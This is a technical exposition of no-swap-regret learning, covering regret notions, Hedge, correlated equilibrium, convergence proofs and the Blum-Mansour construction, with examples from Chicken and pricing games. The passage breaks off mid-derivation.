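# No-swap-regret learning and its convergence to correlated equilibrium, with results from repeated pricing games

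## Repeated games, regret and correlated equilibrium

No-swap-regret learning is a way of making the same decision many times, against rivals or an environment the learner cannot predict, so that no simple change would have done much better in hindsight. Such a change replaces some action a with another action b every time the learner played a. The learner has low swap regret if even the best set of these replacements would have added almost nothing to its earnings per round. This matters mostly because, when every player in a repeated game has low swap regret, the record of their joint play is close to a correlated equilibrium, a looser form of mutual stability than Nash equilibrium. Pricing is a natural test because sellers repeatedly set prices against the same rivals, and because real prices are often much higher than the near-cost prices that simple theory predicts. Maiti, Liu and colleagues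 (2026) study this puzzle with learners of this kind in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*.

### The repeated game and what a learner sees

A finite game has m players, each with N actions. The number of actions can differ between players, but a common N keeps the formulas short. All players choose at once, and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. A player may also randomise by drawing an action from a probability distribution over the N actions, called a mixed strategy. In the repeated game, the same players play this one-round game T times, and each can base its next choice on whatever it has observed so far.

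The other m − 1 players affect a single learner only through its payoffs. Once they have moved in round t, each of the learner's N actions a has a definite payoff uₜ(a), and these N payoffs fully describe the round for the learner. Payoffs are usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They can arise in any way, since the rivals may be naive, random, learning themselves, or actively hostile.

The feedback model determines what the learner observes after the round. Under full-information feedback, it sees all N payoffs, including those of the actions it did not choose. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the payoff of the action it played. Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, give the example of a commuter who learns the travel time only for the road she took.

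### External, internal and swap regret

Regret is the difference between what some alternative policy would have earned over T rounds and what the learner earned. The alternatives must come from a limited class, because no algorithm can guarantee a total reward close to that of the best sequence of actions chosen round by round in hindsight. Blum and Mansour show this in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* with an adversary that, in each round, gives a reward of 1 to the action the learner is least likely to choose and 0 to all the others. With N actions, the learner's expected total is at most T/N, while the best sequence earns T.

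External regret allows the most modest alternative, a single action played throughout. Writing aₜ for the action the learner chose in round t, it is

external regret = max over b of Σₜ [uₜ(b) − uₜ(aₜ)].

Swap regret allows a replacement rule φ, which assigns to each action a one substitute φ(a), possibly a itself:

swap regret = max over φ of Σₜ [uₜ(φ(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

There are N to the power N such rules, or ten billion for ten actions, but finding the maximum does not require checking them all. The substitute chosen for one action does not affect the rounds in which the learner played another, so the maximum splits into N separate problems, one for each action. The problem for action a is to find the single action that would have done best in the rounds where the learner played a. The maximum is the sum of the N resulting gains. When the learner randomises, the same formulas hold in expectation,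 with each round in the problem for a weighted by the probability of a in that round.

Internal regret is the older refinement, which Foster and Vohra introduced in the 1990s. It permits only one replacement, of one action by one other, and leaves the rest of the record alone. Blum and Mansour's illustration is an investor who hears that "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead." Since internal regret is the largest of the N gains and swap regret is their sum, the two are never far apart. *On Local Regret* (2012) sets out the relations compactly:

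internal regret ≤ swap regret ≤ N × internal regret, and external regret ≤ swap regret.

The last inequality holds because "always play b" is the replacement rule that sends every action to b. For a fixed number of actions, average internal regret goes to zero exactly when average swap regret does. A no-swap-regret learner is an algorithm whose swap regret divided by T goes to zero against any opponents, so its average external regret goes to zero too.

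The converse fails, and three actions are enough to show it. Suppose the payoffs alternate as follows.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Learner plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Even | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | B |

The learner earns 0.5 in every round, for a total of T/2. Playing only A or only B would have earned T/4. Playing only C would have earned 1 in half the rounds, which also totals T/2. No fixed action would have earned more than the learner did, so its external regret is zero. But in every round where it played A, C would have earned 0.5 more. Replacing A with C in those rounds and keeping B in the others would have gained T/4, so the average swap regret is 1/4 per round however long the game lasts.

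As a fixed choice, C has no value in the even rounds, but the learner's own behaviour already separates the even rounds from the odd ones. Hartline (2026), in the review article *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, credits Camara and colleagues with the general interpretation. In their reading, a learner that acts differently in different rounds reveals that it had some information about which round was which, and low swap regret requires it to have used that information fully.

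Such an example is impossible with only two actions. The policy "always play B" changes only the rounds in which the learner played A, so it is the same as replacing A with B, and likewise for "always play A". Swap regret is therefore at most twice the external regret (counting a negative external regret as zero).

All these comparisons use the payoff b would have earned against the moves the rivals actually made in round t, and ignore how the rivals might have reacted later. Hartline calls the underlying model stateless, meaning that an action affects only the payoff of its own round. This is a limitation when opponents respond to past play, because a deviation that looks profitable by the regret formula might have provoked a reply that lowered later payoffs, and one that looks unprofitable might have raised them.

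### Hedge

A learner that never randomises cannot guarantee low regret against opponents it knows nothing about. An opponent who can predict its choice gives that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1, so the learner earns nothing. Over T rounds, the learner picks at least one of its N actions no more than T/N times, and always playing that action would have earned at least T(1 − 1/N). The obvious rule of playing whichever action has earned the most so far has this problem. Hartline gives a two-action sequence on which that rule earns zero while either action, held fixed, earns about T/2.

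Hedge, also called multiplicative weights or exponential weights, softens the rule. Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Freund and Schapire (1997) developed it. Let Uₜ₋₁(a) be the total that action a would have earned in rounds 1 to t − 1. In round t, Hedge plays a with probability

pₜ(a) = exp(η Uₜ₋₁(a)) / Σ_b exp(η Uₜ₋₁(b)).

Equivalently, every action starts with weight 1, each round multiplies the weight of action a by exp(η uₜ(a)), and the learner plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. If η is ln 2, for instance, a payoff of 1 doubles an action's weight. With two actions, A and B, whose payoffs so far total 3 and 1, the weights are 8 and 2, so the learner plays A with probability 0.8. A larger learning rate η makes the learner switch faster from bad actions to ones that have done well, but also makes it easier for a hostile opponent to exploit.

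With η = √(ln N / T), the expected external regret of Hedge is at most 2√(T ln N) for any sequence of payoffs. (Hartline proves this with weights that are powers of 1 + η, which is nearly the same for small η.) The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average per round shrinks. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 304, or 0.03 per round; for a million rounds, it is 0.003 per round. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so going from ten actions to a hundred raises it by a factor of only √2. Choosing η this way requires knowing T in advance. A learner that does not know T can guess it and double the guess whenever the game outlasts it. Blum and Mansour note that this increases the bound by only a constant factor.

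Hedge needs full information because it updates the weight of every action. Under bandit feedback, the standard approach is to estimate the missing payoffs. The learner divides the payoff it observed by the probability with which it chose that action, and enters zero for all the others. An action with probability 0.1 is thus credited with ten times its payoff one time in ten, so the estimate is correct on average. The learner also occasionally picks an action uniformly at random, which keeps the probabilities from becoming tiny and making the estimates enormous. This algorithm is called Exp3, and Hartline reports a regret bound of 2.63√(T N ln N) for it from Auer and colleagues (2002). The bound grows with √(N ln N) in the number of actions, where Hedge's grows with √(ln N). With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the guarantee weakens from 0.03 per round to about 0.13.

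Both bounds apply only to external regret. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) cites work by Stoltz and Lugosi on strategies whose average external regret vanishes while their internal regret grows in proportion to T. The Hedge guarantee alone does not rule out a record like the one in the A, B, C example.

### Correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently and no player can gain by changing only its own mixed strategy. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can compute one in every two-player game. Hartline concludes from this that simple learning rules cannot in general be expected to reach one quickly.

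Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, dropped the requirement of independence. The usual way to picture his idea is with a mediator. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution p that all players know, and tells each player its own part and nothing else. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow its recommendation, assuming the others follow theirs. In symbols, for every player i, every recommended action a and every alternative b,

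Σ p(a, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the combinations a₋ᵢ of the other players' actions. The expression is the gain from playing b whenever the mediator says a. It has the same form as the gain from one replacement in the definition of swap regret, with probabilities in place of rounds.

The game of Chicken shows what correlation can add. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

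| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

There are three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other yields, for payoffs of 7 and 2. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3 and both expect 4⅔. The mediator now chooses with equal probability among the three cells other than (dare, dare). A player who hears "dare" knows that the other has been told to yield, and gets 7 by obeying or 6 by disobeying. A player who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or dare. Obeying gives an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and daring gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. No lottery over the Nash equilibria can give both players 5, because their payoffs in those equilibria sum to at most 9⅓.

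The equilibrium requires the mediator to tell each player only their own recommendation. If the mediator announced the whole draw publicly, a player who heard (yield, yield) would dare and get 7 instead of 6.

An approximate version of correlated equilibrium is more useful for learners with finite experience. In an ε-correlated equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε on average by using a replacement rule. Suppose the mediator in Chicken now recommends (yield, yield) with probability 0.6 and each of the two outcomes where only one player dares with probability 0.2. If both players obey, each averages 5.4. But a player who dares on hearing "yield" gains 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 2 with probability 0.2, for an average gain of 0.2. The distribution is therefore a 0.2-correlated equilibrium and no longer an exact one.

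The mediator is only a way to state the condition, and Aumann's 1987 paper does not use one. If the players share the same prior beliefs about the state of the world, which includes their choices, and each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. Learning can also lead to correlated equilibrium without a mediator, and it doesn't require a common prior. People seem to respond to real mediators roughly as the theory predicts. *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich with a Chicken game, in which subjects followed about 75% of recommendations from devices that were correlated equilibria, but still followed 53% of those from devices that were not.

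### Coarse correlated equilibrium, and where Nash fits

A weaker condition gives the player less room to deviate. Each player must decide in advance, before hearing anything, whether to bind itself to the mediator's draw or to pick one fixed action of its own. If every player prefers to bind itself when the others do, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium: for every player i and every action b,

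Σ p(a) [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] ≤ 0,

where a now stands for the whole combination of actions and the sum runs over all combinations. This corresponds to external regret as correlated equilibrium corresponds to swap regret. Moulin and Vial proposed the concept in 1978 as an extension of Aumann's; researchers on regret later rediscovered it, and the present name comes from a 2004 book by Young.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. To see the first inclusion, suppose a mediator draws recommendations from a Nash equilibrium. The players' actions are drawn independently, so a player learns nothing from a recommendation about what the others will do. Every action the player uses with positive probability is already a best response to the others' mixed strategies, so obeying is optimal. The second inclusion holds because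 adding up a correlated equilibrium's inequalities for a fixed alternative b over all recommendations a gives exactly the coarse inequality for b. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, both of the larger sets are nonempty, and since linear inequalities define them, a linear program can find a member of either.

Hartline distinguishes Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6 for both players. The only Nash equilibrium is to mix equally among the three actions, which risks ties. If a mediator instead draws equally among the six combinations without a tie, both players score higher on average, and the result is a correlated equilibrium. If the mediator draws only (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors), the result is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one. Following the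 mediator scores 0 on average, and no fixed action scores more, but a player told to play paper knows the opponent will play scissors and would switch to rock.

As in the case of regret, the gap between the two correlated concepts closes when each player has only two actions. With three it can be wide, as a game of Moulin and Vial's shows:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
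| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top always gives the row player a higher payoff than Bottom. Once Bottom is eliminated, Left always gives the column player a higher payoff than Centre or Right, and Top is the row player's best reply to Left. So (Top, Left), where each player gets 3, is the only correlated equilibrium and the only Nash equilibrium. The distribution that puts 1/3 on each diagonal cell is still a coarse correlated equilibrium, because each player's expected payoff is 4, while the best fixed action would give 8/3.

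Two players who cycled down that diagonal for T rounds would have no external regret, because each would earn an average of 4/3 more per round than its best fixed action. But each would have swap regret of 2T/3, because the row player could have gained 2 in every third round by playing Top in place of Bottom, and the column player could have gained 2 in another third of the rounds by playing Left in place of Centre.

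## Why low swap regret makes joint play a correlated equilibrium

For any record of play, a player's swap regret per round equals the most it could gain on average by disobeying a mediator who picks a round at random from that record and recommends the actions played in it. In the diagonal example, the row player's swap regret is therefore also its incentive to disobey a mediator who recommends the diagonal.

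### The proof

Suppose m players have played T rounds. Let aₜ be the combination of actions in round t, and let D be the empirical distribution of play, so that D(a) is the share of rounds in which aₜ = a. The theorem is that if every player's swap regret is at most εT, then D is an ε-correlated equilibrium.

Take one player i and one replacement rule φ. In a round where the players chose a, applying φ would have changed player i's payoff by

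g(a) = uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a).

This change depends on which combination occurred and not on when it occurred. Combination a came up in T × D(a) rounds, so adding up the changes round by round gives the same total as adding them up combination by combination:

(1/T) Σₜ g(aₜ) = Σₐ D(a) g(a).

The left side is the average amount player i would have gained by applying φ to its past actions. It is at most the player's swap regret divided by T, which is at most ε. The right side is player i's expected gain from applying φ to the recommendations of a mediator who draws from D, assuming the others obey. This holds for every player and every rule φ, so no player can gain more than ε by disobeying, and D is by definition an ε-correlated equilibrium.

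In Hartline's description, the mediator picks one of the T past rounds at random and tells each player their own action in that round.

Suppose that in ten rounds of Chicken, both players yield in six, only the column player dares in two, and only the row player dares in the other two. If the row player had dared in all eight rounds where it yielded, it would have gained a net 2, so its swap regret is 0.2 per round. A player could gain the same amount per round, on average, by disobeying a mediator who drew these outcomes with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

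The converse also holds because the formula is an equality. If the record is an ε-correlated equilibrium, every player's swap regret is at most εT. Allowing only constant rules ("always play b") gives the same link between external regret and coarse correlated equilibrium. Neither version requires a player to know the others' payoffs, or even that it is in a game.

If all the players are no-swap-regret learners, ε goes to zero as T grows, and so does the distance from D to the set of correlated equilibria. Suppose the distance did not go to zero. Then D would be at least some fixed distance from the set for infinitely many values of T. Because D spreads probability over finitely many combinations, some sequence of these distributions would converge to a limit. The limit would satisfy the equilibrium inequalities with ε equal to zero, so it would belong to the set. But it would also be at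 least the fixed distance from the set, which is a contradiction.

For a fixed ε, however, low swap regret limits only how much a player could gain by switching actions, so play can still be very different from any correlated equilibrium. Suppose a player has two actions, which pay 0.50 and 0.51 whatever the others do. Only the second can be played in a correlated equilibrium, but always choosing the first gives an average swap regret of just 0.01.

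### From calibrated forecasts to regret

The first proof that learning leads to correlated equilibrium, in Foster and Vohra's *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), started from players' forecasts rather than their regret. It assumed that each player forecasts the opponent's next action and plays a best response to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated. For example, over all the rounds in which the forecast was "70% yield, 30% dare", the opponent must have yielded about 70% of the time.

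Whenever the row player chose an action x, it was a best response to that round's forecast. An action that is a best response to each of several forecasts is also a best response to their average, because expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities. Calibration makes the average forecast over the rounds where the row player chose x equal, in the limit, to the opponent's actual frequencies of play in those rounds. So x is, in the limit, a best response to those frequencies, as correlated equilibrium requires.

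The argument can fail when a player has more than one best action. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails; the row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ. Suppose that in every round each player forecasts a 50% chance that the other will show heads. Each is then indifferent between heads and tails, so both could play heads in odd rounds and tails in even ones. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the row player wins every round, and the column player could have won every round by swapping heads and tails. Foster and Vohra exclude such cases by requiring each player to break ties the same way every time.

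A player also needs a way to make calibrated forecasts. No deterministic method is calibrated against every possible sequence, so Foster and Vohra construct a randomised one. They prove that it is calibrated by showing that it has low regret over its choice of forecasts, and they remark in a late note that a low-regret procedure would lead to correlated equilibrium anyway.

In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) proved a result that doesn't rely on forecasts. The empirical distribution of joint play converges to the set of correlated equilibria if and only if, for every pair of actions a and b, each player's regret for not playing b whenever it played a vanishes. They also introduced regret matching, a simple rule that produces this convergence when all players follow it. Ties no longer need special treatment, because regret measures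 the payoffs a player missed, regardless of why it chose its actions.

### What many players change

The proof does not depend on the number of players. Each player's condition involves only its own regret, so the error in the record is the largest average swap regret among the players, not the sum. *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) gives the theorem in this form. If a hundred players each have an average swap regret of 0.01, their record is a 0.01-correlated equilibrium. But if 99 of them have no swap regret and the last has an average of 0.2, the record is only a 0.2-correlated equilibrium.

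A small sum is still useful because no player's swap regret can exceed it. Swap regret is never negative, since one of the replacement rules leaves every action unchanged and so gains nothing. External regret can be negative, as in the diagonal example, where both players had an external regret of −4/3 per round. One player's negative external regret can therefore offset another's large positive regret and leave a sum close to zero.

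When players randomise, the frequencies of the actions they draw can differ from the probabilities they chose. Let pₜ(a) be the probability of combination a in round t, which is the product of the probabilities that the players' mixed strategies assign to their own actions in a. Let P be the average of these distributions over the T rounds. If the players measure regret in expected payoffs, using everyone's mixed strategies, the proof above applies to P without change. An outside observer sees only D, the record of the actions drawn.

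D can be close enough to P even when there are many players and the game visits few of their possible combinations of actions. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion combinations, and a game of a million rounds can visit at most 0.01% of them. This can be enough because an ε-correlated equilibrium requires the average gain under D to be close to the average gain under P for each player and each replacement rule, but does not require D to match P on every combination. With m players and N actions each, there are m × N^N of these averages, because each player has N^N replacement rules.

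For one player and one rule, consider the difference in each round between the gain from the actions drawn and the gain expected from the mixed strategies. Whatever happened earlier, this difference has an expected value of zero. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the gain itself always lies between −1 and 1. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound for sums of this kind, allows the learners to react to past draws. It shows that the total difference over T rounds exceeds s with probability at most exp(−s²/2T). Multiplying this probability by m × N^N gives an upper limit on the chance that any of the averages is off by more than s/T. Setting that limit equal to δ and solving for s gives the result: if P is an ε-correlated equilibrium, then with probability at least 1 − δ, D is an ε′-correlated equilibrium, where

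ε′ = ε + √(2 (ln m + N ln N + ln(1/δ)) / T).

The sampling error depends on the number of players, m, only through ln m. With ten actions, a million rounds and δ = 1%, the error is 0.0075 for two players and 0.0083 for a thousand. The same bound applies to learners that respond to their rivals' actual moves and whose regret guarantee averages only over their own random draws.

The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and in general no algorithm can make it shrink faster. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that even opponents who repeat a fixed mixed strategy produce random fluctuations of that size. Any guarantee of faster convergence therefore has to be about P.

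### What does not have to settle

Hart and Mas-Colell stress that the record converges to the set of correlated equilibria, but not necessarily to a point in it. In Chicken, for example, suppose the row player dares and the column player yields for 1 round, then they exchange roles for 10 rounds, exchange them again for 100, and so on. Every round is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player ever has any swap regret. But each phase is much longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the share of rounds in which the row player dared and the row player's average payoff never converge. Measured at the end of each phase, the share alternates between about 91% and 9%, and the average payoff between about 6.5 and 2.5.

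Even when the record does converge, the players may never stop changing their actions. Hartline shows this with the version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie costs both players 6. The players start at (rock, scissors) and take turns to switch to the best response to the other's last action:

(rock, scissors) → (rock, paper) → (scissors, paper) → (scissors, rock) → (paper, rock) → (paper, scissors) → (rock, scissors).

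The cycle then repeats forever. The record approaches the correlated equilibrium described earlier, an even split over the six combinations without a tie. For instance, in the rounds where the row player chose rock, the column player chose paper half the time and scissors half the time. Against that mixture, rock averages 0, paper −3.5 and scissors −2.5. A player who noticed the cycle could predict each move and win every round. Swap regret does not include this missed gain, because a replacement rule can depend only on the player's own action and not on the round.

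The limit need not be a Nash equilibrium either. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that all players see the same history, which can coordinate their choices much as a mediator would. The players may benefit from this coordination, as in a three-action game due to Shapley that Foster and Vohra discuss. Six of the nine action combinations pay 1 to one player and 0 to the other, and the remaining three pay both players 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is 1/3. Playing the six paying combinations with equal probability is a correlated equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff is 1/2.

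Low swap regret does lead to Nash equilibrium in one special class of games. *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider, 2024) studies symmetric two-player zero-sum games, such as ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where both players have the same actions and face the same payoffs. If both players run the same no-swap-regret algorithm from the same starting point, then in almost all such games their mixed strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

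Almost every game of this kind has only one correlated equilibrium, in which both players independently use some mixed strategy y, so the average P must converge to it. The two players use the same mixed strategy xₜ in each round, so the probability that both choose action a is xₜ(a)². Over the whole game, the average of xₜ(a) must approach y(a), and the average of xₜ(a)² must approach y(a)². The variance of xₜ(a) across rounds therefore goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which xₜ is far from y.

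Paes Leme and colleagues compared two algorithms over 10,000 steps of rock-paper-scissors. With a no-swap-regret algorithm by Blum and Mansour, each of the nine combinations of moves had an average probability of 0.111, as in the Nash equilibrium. With Hedge, each of the three ties had an average probability of 0.120 and every other combination 0.105, because both players used the same strategy at each step and it kept circling the equilibrium.

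The result depends on all of its symmetry conditions. When the two players started from different points, the Blum–Mansour algorithm did not settle in the same game. Matching Pennies is zero-sum but not symmetric, since one player wants the coins to match and the other does not. Each player has only two actions there, so Hedge has low swap regret as well as low external regret. But unless it starts exactly at the equilibrium, Hedge moves away from it, towards mixed strategies that choose one side almost every time. Even so, the record of joint play approaches a probability of 1/4 for each combination of actions, which is the game's only correlated equilibrium and the same distribution that tossing two fair coins would produce.

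Play can be chaotic even when every player has low swap regret. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs games with six players and two actions each, where a player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from two-player games against the others. The players follow replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of Hedge. Three of the players form a system known to be chaotic, and the other three are copies of them. If the copies start in the same state as the originals, the mixed strategies move chaotically for ever. But each player's total swap regret remains bounded, so average swap regret falls in proportion to 1/T. The players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, while the frequencies of pairs of actions converge to those of a correlated equilibrium that is not Nash.

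A randomly chosen start has probability zero of being one of these matching starts. The chaos requires a matching start, but play still doesn't settle when the start is slightly mismatched. In simulations by Piliouras and colleagues, the mismatch grew until play entered a repeating cycle, and tiny differences in the starting point determined which cycle it was.

### Reaching any chosen equilibrium

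Maiti and colleagues prove that two no-swap-regret learners can converge to any correlated equilibrium, so the convergence guarantee does not rule out any of them. Their construction is for a pricing game with k possible prices, but it relies only on payoffs being bounded.

Let μ be any correlated equilibrium, and let T be a perfect square. Construct a schedule in which the number of times each pair of prices appears is its probability under μ multiplied by √T, rounded down to a whole number. The schedule has between √T − k² and √T rounds. Each learner plays its own part and starts again at the end. If either sees the other depart from the schedule, it switches permanently to a standard no-swap-regret algorithm from the next round on.

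One correlated equilibrium in Chicken puts probability 1/3 on each cell other than (dare, dare). For this equilibrium and T = 10,000, the schedule has 33 rounds of each of the three cells, or 99 rounds in total. The learners complete the schedule 101 times and have one round left over.

When both learners follow the schedule, the record of play differs from μ only because of rounding and an unfinished last cycle, and both effects vanish as T grows. No replacement rule raises a learner's expected payoff under μ, so each learner's swap regret comes from these small differences and is at most of order k²√T. If an opponent departs from the schedule, the learner loses at most one unit of payoff in that round and then switches to its standard algorithm, which drives swap regret per round to zero. Each learner is therefore a no-swap-regret learner, even against hostile opponents.

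Both learners in this example know the schedule, so in the rounds where both yield, either could gain by daring, just as if the mediator had announced the draw publicly. Swap regret doesn't capture this gain because a rule that replaces yielding with daring applies to every round in which the learner yields. That includes the rounds where the other player dares, and the losses there outweigh the gain.

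Foster and Vohra proved earlier that in almost every game, some pair of calibrated forecasting rules leads to any given correlated equilibrium. Their method also begins with a fixed sequence of play, and each player's forecast is the opponent's distribution under the chosen equilibrium, given the player's own next action. In one of the exceptions they describe, two of the row player's actions are best responses only when the column player is certain to play one particular action, so a row player with a fixed way of breaking ties never mixes them. As a result, calibrated players get 1 each and cannot reach an equilibrium that gives each player 2. The construction by Maiti and colleagues has no such exceptions, and its learners keep their guarantee even when the opponent ignores the schedule.

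Two independently written programs would be very unlikely to share a schedule like this, so the construction is not a prediction about ordinary algorithms. It does settle that, for two players with low swap regret, the possible limits of play are exactly the correlated equilibria. Low swap regret alone therefore implies a conclusion about long-run play only if that conclusion holds in every correlated equilibrium of the game. In a game with a single correlated equilibrium, low swap regret determines the whole long-run record. In Chicken, the row player's average payoff could still be anywhere from 2 to 7. Narrowing that range requires further facts about the learners, such as their update rules, learning rates and starting points.

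## Building a no-swap-regret learner from copies of Hedge

Convergence to correlated equilibrium requires low swap regret, and Hedge alone guarantees only low external regret. In 2007, Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret, by running one copy of the original algorithm for each action. Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, needs much less computation per round, but the guarantee for its simplest form depends on how the opponents behave.

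### The algorithm

The best replacement for each action can be chosen separately, so a learner has low swap regret if it has low external regret within the rounds where it played each action. Roth (2025), in *Minimizing Swap Regret*, therefore starts with the idea of running N copies of a low-external-regret algorithm, one per action, and making copy i responsible for the rounds in which the learner plays i. This plan is circular as stated, because the learner needs to know which copy is responsible before it can draw an action, but the responsible copy depends on the action drawn.

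Blum and Mansour remove the circularity by choosing the learner's probabilities carefully. Each round has four steps:

1. Each copy of Hedge produces a distribution over the N actions. Let q(i, b) be the probability that copy i gives to action b. These distributions are the rows of an N × N matrix Q.
2. The learner computes a distribution p that satisfies p = pQ. Written out, p(b) = Σᵢ p(i) q(i, b) for every action b.
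3. The learner draws its action from p.
4. The learner observes the payoff u(b) of every action b. Copy i receives p(i) u(b) as the payoff of b and updates its weights in the usual way.

A distribution p with p = pQ is a stationary distribution of Q. If an action i is drawn from p and then replaced by action b with probability q(i, b), the resulting action still has distribution p. Every matrix whose rows are probability distributions has at least one stationary distribution. With Hedge there is exactly one, because every entry of Q is positive.

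The learner could instead pick copy i with probability p(i) and then draw an action from row i. It would still play b with probability p(b), because Σᵢ p(i) q(i, b) = p(b). So the probability of using copy i equals the probability of playing action i, and step 4 scales copy i's payoffs by this probability. Hartline calls the method stationary delegation.

In the A, B, C example, suppose the learner kept playing A in odd rounds, when A's payoff is 0.5 and C's is 1, and B in even rounds. Because of the scaling, copy A would receive payoffs only from the odd rounds. With η = 0.1, after 40 odd rounds its weight on C would be e² ≈ 7.4 times its weight on A. The learner could not then keep playing A with certainty, because p = pQ allows p(A) = 1 only if copy A also puts probability 1 on A. Copy B would receive payoffs only from the even rounds, where B is the best action, so it would not shift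 weight away from B.

### One round with two actions

In an example with two actions, A and B, copy A currently has the distribution (0.9, 0.1) and copy B has (0.3, 0.7). The stationary distribution p balances the probability moving each way, so p(A) × 0.1 = p(B) × 0.3, which gives p = (0.75, 0.25). The payoffs turn out to be 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B, and the learning rate is η = 1.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
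|---|---|---|
| Distribution before the round | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Scaling factor p(i) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Payoffs received | (0.15, 0.75) | (0.05, 0.25) |
| Factors applied to the weights | (1.16, 2.12) | (1.05, 1.28) |
| Distribution after the round | (0.83, 0.17) | (0.26, 0.74) |

The new stationary distribution is about (0.61, 0.39), so the learner has moved towards the action that paid more.

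The learner's expected payoff in the round is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.40. Copy A's expected payoff, computed from its own distribution and scaled payoffs, is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.21, and copy B's is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.19. The two copies' payoffs also add up to 0.40, and the proof below depends on this equality.

A single copy of Hedge starting the round at (0.75, 0.25) with the same learning rate would have moved further, to about (0.57, 0.43). The scaling shrinks each copy's payoffs, so the combined learner reacts more slowly than plain Hedge at the same η, which affects comparisons between the two in simulations.

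### Why swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets

Let Rᵢ be the external regret of copy i on the payoffs it received over T rounds. By definition, for every action b,

Σₜ pₜ(i) uₜ(b) − Σₜ pₜ(i) Σ_c qₜ(i, c) uₜ(c) ≤ Rᵢ.

Now take any replacement rule φ. Set b = φ(i) in the inequality for copy i, and add the N inequalities together:

Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i) uₜ(φ(i)) − Σₜ Σ_c [Σᵢ pₜ(i) qₜ(i, c)] uₜ(c) ≤ Σᵢ Rᵢ.

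The first term is the learner's expected payoff if it had applied φ in every round. The expression in square brackets equals pₜ(c) because pₜ is stationary, so the second term is the learner's actual expected payoff. The difference is the learner's regret for not using φ. It is at most Σᵢ Rᵢ for every φ, so swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets.

The proof uses only Hedge's external-regret guarantee, so the copies can run any algorithm that has one, including the optimistic variants that speed up convergence in self-play, and different copies can run different algorithms. But the guarantee must hold for arbitrary payoff sequences. Even if the true payoffs were independent draws from a fixed distribution, copy i would receive them multiplied by pₜ(i), which depends on all earlier rounds. Hartline notes that the construction therefore fails for algorithms whose guarantees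 cover only independent draws.

With Hedge, each Rᵢ is at most 2√(T ln N), so swap regret is at most 2N√(T ln N), the bound Roth derives. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.30 per round, ten times the bound on Hedge's external regret.

### Removing a factor of √N

The scaling factors pₜ(i) add up to 1 in each round, so the copies share the payoffs. The bound of 2N√(T ln N) instead assumes that every copy receives full-sized payoffs in every round. Let Tᵢ = Σₜ pₜ(i), the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays i. No action's total payoff in copy i can exceed Tᵢ, and T₁ + … + T_N = T.

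Hedge has a finer guarantee that takes this into account. Its external regret is at most ηG + (ln N)/η for any η up to 1, where G is the total payoff of the best fixed action. For copy i, G is at most Tᵢ. If all the copies use the same learning rate, the sum of their regrets is at most

Σᵢ (ηTᵢ + (ln N)/η) = ηT + (N ln N)/η.

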